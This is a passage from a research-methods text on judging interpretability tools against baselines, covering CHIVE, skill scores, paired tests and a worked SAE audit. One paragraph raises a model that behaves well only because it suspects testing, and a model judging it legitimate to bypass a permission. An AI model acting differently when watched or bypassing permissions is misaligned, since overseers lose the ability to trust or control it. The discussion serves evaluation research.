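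A predictor then receives the original conversation and a description of an edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The test leaves out cases in between. The false claims are usually plausible because the investigator considered them promising enough to test.

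Some predictors could also query the model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools. The first is an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations. The second is a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in prose. The third lists the most active SAE features at selected tokens, with their labels. The table gives the ROC AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

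| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. They also found no benefit from varying the number of queries and tokens, or from having another model revise each tool's instructions overnight. In a separate analysis, the loss from the natural-language autoencoder with Opus 4.8 was 0.012 rather than the 0.006 in the table, but its confidence interval includes zero.

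The predictors did use the tools. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". These changes lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they describe what the model represents but not what causes what. They looked for any statement in the autoencoder's output that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the forecasts made from the conversation alone raised the AUC by only 0.001, apparently because the predictor could already get most of the same information from the conversation.

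In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked Gemma about the goals of Twitch streamers, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the setting didn't matter. It had given the right answer without the autoencoder.

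Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something such as a secret word. The word stands out in those tests because it is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause of the behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but success at finding planted secrets doesn't show that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

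Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, using the same data in each case. Both times, the outsider predicted these effects as well as the model itself did. If they had compared the trained model only with its untrained version, its improvement could have looked like self-knowledge.

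### Comparators that contain the answer

A comparator can also be too strong. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a small set of added weights so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections between a model's parts. The resulting circuits predicted the original model's errors better than ordinary circuits of the same size in 10 of the 11 settings that allowed a comparison.

In these tasks, the model is correct if it gives the right token a higher score than any of the listed alternatives. The margin between the right token's score and the highest-scoring alternative's is therefore positive on every success and negative on every error, so ranking prompts by this margin gives an ROC AUC of 1 by definition. No circuit can exceed that, and we would learn nothing about a circuit from its having a lower AUC.

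A fair confidence baseline uses the gap between the model's two highest scores, which can be calculated without knowing the correct token. If the model scores "Mary" at 5.0 and "John" at 4.8, the gap is 0.2 whichever name is correct. The margin, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's, is +0.2 if the answer is Mary and −0.2 if it is John, so calculating it requires the answer key.

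The comparison with ordinary circuits may also be too easy because Senthil Kumar trains the added weights to imitate the original model's output, including its errors, but doesn't train the ordinary circuits this way. Training the same weights around a random set of connections would show how much of the advantage comes from imitation.

The predictor under test can contain the answer too. For IOI, Huang and colleagues use either the prompt or the model's output to infer which position the model should have stored. Inferring it from the prompt amounts to solving the task, and errors can then be found by comparing that solution with the model's answer. The AUC of 0.999 on IOI therefore measures real forecasting only if the position came from the model's output.

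Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by letting predictors read activations but not change them or edit the prompt. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it is supposed to forecast. However, this restriction excludes the interventions that researchers normally use to establish causes. It also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

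### What a lost comparison implies

Researchers disagree about how much these results count against interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs improve our understanding of networks, they should also improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. On this view, repeated ties with simpler methods are evidence that SAEs don't yet provide much understanding.

The objection is weaker when the best comparator is a linear probe, because a probe also reads activations and many researchers would call it an interpretability method. If logistic regression beats an SAE probe, the result is evidence against splitting activations into features for that purpose, but not against using the model's internals. The results from *Pando* and CHIVE are more serious because their strongest comparators don't use internals.

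Even then, the tests may not cover the cases where internal tools matter most. A member of the CHIVE team argues this in a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026). The commenter accepts that the test was fair and says the result lowered their opinion of the tools. But CHIVE can include only behaviour that someone can investigate by editing prompts, which favours predictors that read text. A model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, without saying so. It's very hard to write a realistic prompt that offers a chance to do serious harm, so editing prompts may never show whether the suspicion mattered.

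This argument identifies where the tools might be useful, but provides no evidence that they work there. Anthropic already uses them for such questions in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a blog post about the study, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that most of these case studies don't compare the tools with someone who only read the transcript. The claims also tend to imply a forecast. For example, saying that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools pass a test like CHIVE.

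Another defence is that the tools are for suggesting explanations, which researchers then test in other ways. But this use also needs a text-only comparator, as a test by Karvonen and colleagues shows. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour, described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

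Understanding may also improve more than forecasts do. *Pando* used F1 to score whether the inferred rule named the right fields. For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. With the most complicated rules, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7% and accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because a predictor that knows which fields matter still has to work out their thresholds. Relevance patching can therefore be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on a particular field, even though it improves accuracy only slightly. This evidence is persuasive because *Pando* scored understanding against a known rule and compared it with what the ten examples alone could reveal.

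## Measuring and reporting the margin over a baseline

Relevance patching raised accuracy on *Pando* from 75.0% to 79.7%. The ten examples alone had left only 25 points to gain, so this was 19% of the largest possible improvement. Forecasters call such a fraction a skill score. If S is a predictor's score, B is the baseline's score and the metric's best value is 1,

skill = (S − B) / (1 − B).

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives a more general formula that replaces the 1 with the metric's perfect score, so it also works for metrics where lower is better, such as the Brier score.

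In the GPT-2 small audit, feature 17,491 has an F1 of 0.792, but its skill depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline F1 | Margin | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-matched random | 0.203 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Always-positive | 0.338 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| The prompt contains "keys" | 0.792 | 0 | 0 |

All three skills are correct, so a skill score means little unless the researcher names the baseline.

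### Tornado forecasts and the first skill scores

Skill scores come from a dispute about tornado forecasts, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes in detail. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental forecasts, each for one district and one period of the day. Of these forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

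| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits that a forecaster would get by chance. Random forecasts at Finley's rate would have had about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert removed these from both the top and the bottom of the fraction hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), which gave Finley a score of 0.216. He attributed the hits above chance to "skill in inference", which may be the first use of "skill" in this sense.

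Others soon proposed different corrections. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-positive rate from recall and got 0.523, which equals the skill of balanced accuracy over a guess. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected accuracy for chance and got 0.355, using the formula now known as Cohen's kappa. Doolittle did not recommend it, because accuracy mixes two very different kinds of forecast and correcting the mixture for chance, he wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

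Finley's forecasts contained information about tornadoes. Their F1 was 0.371, compared with 0.036 for always forecasting a tornado, which is a skill of 0.35. But their accuracy was lower than that of always forecasting "no tornado", with a skill of −0.86.

According to *Forecast verification*, modern meteorologists usually use climatology (the long-term average) or persistence (the assumption that the latest weather will continue) as the baseline, and seldom use chance. Climatology resembles a forecast that gives every input the same probability, q. Persistence is closer to a single-feature baseline, because it relies on one recent measurement.

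### Differences, ratios and skill

On one data set with one baseline, the difference S − B, the ratio S / B and the skill score always rank predictors in the same order. They can disagree when the baselines differ, as they do across data sets with different prevalences. In this invented example, the baseline is always-positive:

| Prevalence | Baseline F1 | Predictor's F1 | Difference | Ratio | Skill |
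|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 5.00 | 0.08 |

Each predictor ranks first on one measure. The top-row predictor gains little in absolute terms but removes half of the remaining shortfall. The bottom-row predictor scores five times as high as the baseline but still performs poorly.

The same thing happens in Lu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B. Their interference ranking beat the failure rate by 0.089 on two-step questions and by 0.200 on facts in Dutch, but its skill score is higher on the two-step questions (0.41, compared with 0.26 on the Dutch facts).

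Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues for reporting the plain difference instead. One reason is that a perfect score is often impossible, so a skill of 0.5 doesn't mean a better predictor could double the margin over the baseline. For example, if a model chooses its answers at random, even a predictor that gave the exact probability of failure on every prompt would sometimes be wrong.

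Skill scores can also be biased, because they divide by a quantity that varies from sample to sample. In one example, Wheatcroft compares two equally good forecasting systems by mean squared error. The difference between their errors averages zero, but the average skill of one over the other is −2 / (N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. This bias is −0.25 with 10 forecasts and −0.007 with 300, so it is serious only for small samples.

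Wheatcroft also warns against comparing skill scores based on different metrics. On the same 300 forecasts, feature 17,491 has a skill of 0.69 in F1 over always-positive, 0.64 in accuracy over always-negative, and 0.55 in Brier score over a constant forecast of q.

The skill score is unstable when the baseline is close to 1. On ConMeC, where Llama-3.2-1B was nearly always wrong, the always-positive baseline had an F1 of 0.989. Raising a predictor's F1 by 0.001 would then raise its skill score by 0.09. Reporting S, B and their difference along with the skill score lets readers see when this happens.

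### Whether the margin is more than noise

Shuffling a predictor's flags shows whether it beats a guess. Comparing it with a baseline that also carries information requires a different method, and the paired bootstrap is a common choice. It estimates how much the margin would vary between samples by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test set:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw N inputs from the test set, with replacement
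    d = F1(predictor) - F1(baseline), both on the drawn inputs
95% interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the d values
```

The comparison is paired because both F1 scores come from the same drawn inputs. As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pairing reduces the variance of the difference when both predictors tend to err on the same inputs, because that variance is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average such as accuracy, which has a standard formula, but this reasoning doesn't cover F1, which isn't an average over inputs.

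Feature 17,491's margin over the always-positive baseline is 0.45, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.55 from a large-sample approximation to the bootstrap. Sampling noise can't explain a margin this large if the prompts are independent.

McNemar's test compares the accuracy of two predictors using only the inputs on which one is right and the other is wrong. If the predictors are equally accurate, each of these disagreements is like the toss of a fair coin. If one predictor is right on b of them and the other on c, the exact p-value is twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses, capped at 1.

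*Given, When, Then, Again* (2026) uses the test to compare a classifier with two of the baselines discussed here. The classifier decides whether repeated steps in software tests are worth extracting for reuse. Of the 197 labelled examples, 72.6% were positive, so always-positive had an F1 of 0.841. A single-feature rule had an F1 of 0.836. The classifier and the single-feature rule disagreed in correctness on 45 examples, and the classifier was right on 31 of them (p = 0.017). Against always-positive, it was right on 34 of 46 (p = 0.002). Both margins in accuracy are therefore unlikely to be noise, although the one over the single-feature rule is modest.

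### A margin of one hit

The earlier example with features A and B has a much smaller margin. Of the 80 failures in 1,000 inputs, the rule "A is active" catches 76. The joint rule, "A and B are active", catches 75 but has a slightly higher F1 (0.852 compared with 0.844).

The result of a paired test depends on how much the flags overlap. Here all of the joint rule's 96 flags are among A's 100, so the rules disagree on just four inputs. The joint rule is right on three of these and A alone on one, which gives an exact p-value of

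p = 2 × (1 + 4) / 16 = 0.625.

Even if the joint rule had been right on all four inputs, the p-value would have been 2 / 16, or 0.125, so no outcome on these inputs could have established that the joint rule is better. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

The paired bootstrap gives a similar result. The difference in F1 is 0.008, with a 95% interval of about −0.013 to 0.028, and the joint rule fails to beat A in about a quarter of the resamples.

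The bootstrap would have been misleading if the joint rule had been right on all four disagreements. About 1.8% of resamples would leave out all four inputs and produce a tie, and the joint rule would be ahead in the rest. The two-sided bootstrap p-value would be about 0.036, compared with 0.125 from the exact test. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, warns that the bootstrap is overconfident in this way when only a few inputs produce disagreements, and uses the exact test for yes-or-no outcomes. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact test whenever there are fewer than 25 disagreements. In simulations in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the exact test was only about three percentage points less likely than the bootstrap to detect a real difference.

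If the joint rule's true accuracy on disagreements is 75%, a researcher would need about 30 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. At four disagreements per 1,000 inputs, that would require a test set of about 7,500 inputs. Writing inputs on which A is active and B is not would take much less work.

Failing to establish a margin doesn't show that there isn't one. To show that two predictors are practically equivalent, a researcher decides in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then checks that the whole interval for the difference is within that limit. The joint rule and A alone would count as equivalent in F1 on inputs like these if the limit were 0.05, but the result would be inconclusive if it were 0.01.

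*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports a near-zero margin for predictors that follow a coding agent's work and forecast whether the agent will fail. Among runs on the same software issue, knowing only which model was running gave a ROC AUC of 0.72, while the predictors scored 0.60 to 0.61. The study then added each predictor's score to a reference that already used the issue's difficulty and the model's identity. For one predictor, this changed the overall ROC AUC by −0.001, with a 90% interval of −0.003 to 0.000. The study found changes equivalent to zero in all 18 configurations, which is much stronger evidence of a tie than a p-value above 0.05 would be.

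### Inputs that come in groups

These methods assume that the inputs are independent. Ten paraphrases of one question provide less information than ten separate questions, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. The grouped errors were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, both reading-comprehension tests, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages.

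The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function that does this for any grouping.

Which grouping to use depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply. The audit's prompts came from four templates and eight objects. No template's accuracy differed from the overall rate by more than four percentage points, but the failure rate varied greatly by object. If a researcher draws eight objects with replacement, "the keys" will be missing from (7/8)⁸, or 34%, of the resamples. In those resamples, the feature flags almost nothing and its F1 is close to zero, while always-positive would have an F1 of 0.139 on the audit's 255 prompts about other objects.

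The feature's whole advantage over always-positive depends on one object, so an interval based on resampling objects would include margins below zero. Eight groups are too few for that interval to be accurate. The interval of 0.35 to 0.55 applies only to new prompts with the same mix of objects.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The margin can also mislead when the baseline is missing or badly made. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-examined models that predict whether people would prefer a different temperature. All of them scored lower on macro F1, which weights each possible answer equally, than random guesses that matched the distribution of answers. A fair comparison includes such baselines and meets five conditions.

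The predictor and its baselines need to use the same split of the data. Related inputs also need to stay on the same side of the split, or a flexible predictor can gain an advantage by memorising near-copies. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) groups prompts by intent and never trains on one prompt from a group while testing on another.

The baseline should receive the same tuning effort as the new method. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) re-examined a neural network that predicted deaths from COVID-19. Only 1.83% of the cases were deaths, and the original study's baselines didn't adjust for this imbalance. The network had a ROC AUC of about 0.7, while logistic regression reached about 0.83 when trained with more weight on deaths. The re-examination used cross-validation instead of the original split, so the comparison isn't exact,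 but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The threshold rule must also be the same, because a difference in cut-offs alone can produce a margin in F1.

The predictor and the baseline should also have access to the same labels. A probe trained on hundreds of known failures may beat a text-only predictor trained on ten because it had more data. If a method is designed to need fewer labels, the researcher can report scores for several training sizes.

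Finally, researchers should fix the baselines before they see the test data. Otherwise they could choose a weak one, or search until they find a rule that fits by chance. In the audit, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found both the feature and the "keys" rule by analysing the same 300 prompts, so neither meets this condition. Fixing the baselines in advance also makes clear how many comparisons the study made. *evalci* corrects its p-values for every pair of models compared, including any the researcher might prefer not to report.

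### Claims and the comparisons they need

| Claim | Comparison | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than guessing" | Random flags at the predictor's own rate; if the predictor was the best of many, the same search on shuffled outcomes | A small p-value |
| "Useful at this prevalence" | The best guess for the chosen metric, such as always-positive for F1, at the deployment prevalence | A margin whose interval lies above the smallest gain worth having |
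| "Needs the whole mechanism" | The best single feature, including surface cues, on held-out inputs and on inputs where the rules disagree | A paired margin above zero, with enough disagreements to test it |
| "Needs access to internals" | The model's confidence, and a capable text-only predictor with the same labelled examples | A paired margin above zero over both |

A forecast's usefulness also depends on what someone can do with it. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always correct but has little value.

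### A completed report for feature 17,491

This report uses the counts and controls published by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi. The F1 scores, intervals and skill scores are calculated from those counts.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target event | The first word that GPT-2 small writes is not exactly the indirect object's name |
| Test set | 300 IOI prompts from four templates and eight objects; 61 failures (q = 0.203) |
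| Predictor | Flag a prompt if feature 17,491 is active at layer 8 on the last three tokens (r = 0.150) |
| Selection | Largest standardised difference among 24,576 features, on the same 300 prompts; no held-out test |
| Counts | 42 true positives, 3 false positives, 19 false negatives, 236 true negatives |
| F1 | 0.792; 95% interval about 0.70 to 0.87 for new prompts with the same mix of objects |
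| Prevalence-matched random | F1 0.203; skill 0.74 |
| Shuffled flags | p = 9 × 10⁻³³; still below 10⁻²⁷ after multiplying by 24,576 |
| Always-positive | F1 0.338; margin 0.45 (about 0.35 to 0.55); skill 0.69 |
| Prompts without "the keys" | F1 about 0, compared with 0.139 for always-positive |
| One-word rule, "keys" | F1 0.792; margin 0; skill 0 |
| Raw activations | ROC AUC 0.929, compared with 0.839 for the feature |
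| Model's confidence | Not tested |
| Removing the feature | Accuracy on "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% |
| Five random seeds | 75.0% to 93.3% of "keys" prompts failed; the feature ranked first in one run |
| Supported claim | GPT-2 small usually fails on these prompts when the object is "the keys" |
| Unsupported claims | Forecasting these failures requires the feature; a representation of cryptographic keys causes them |
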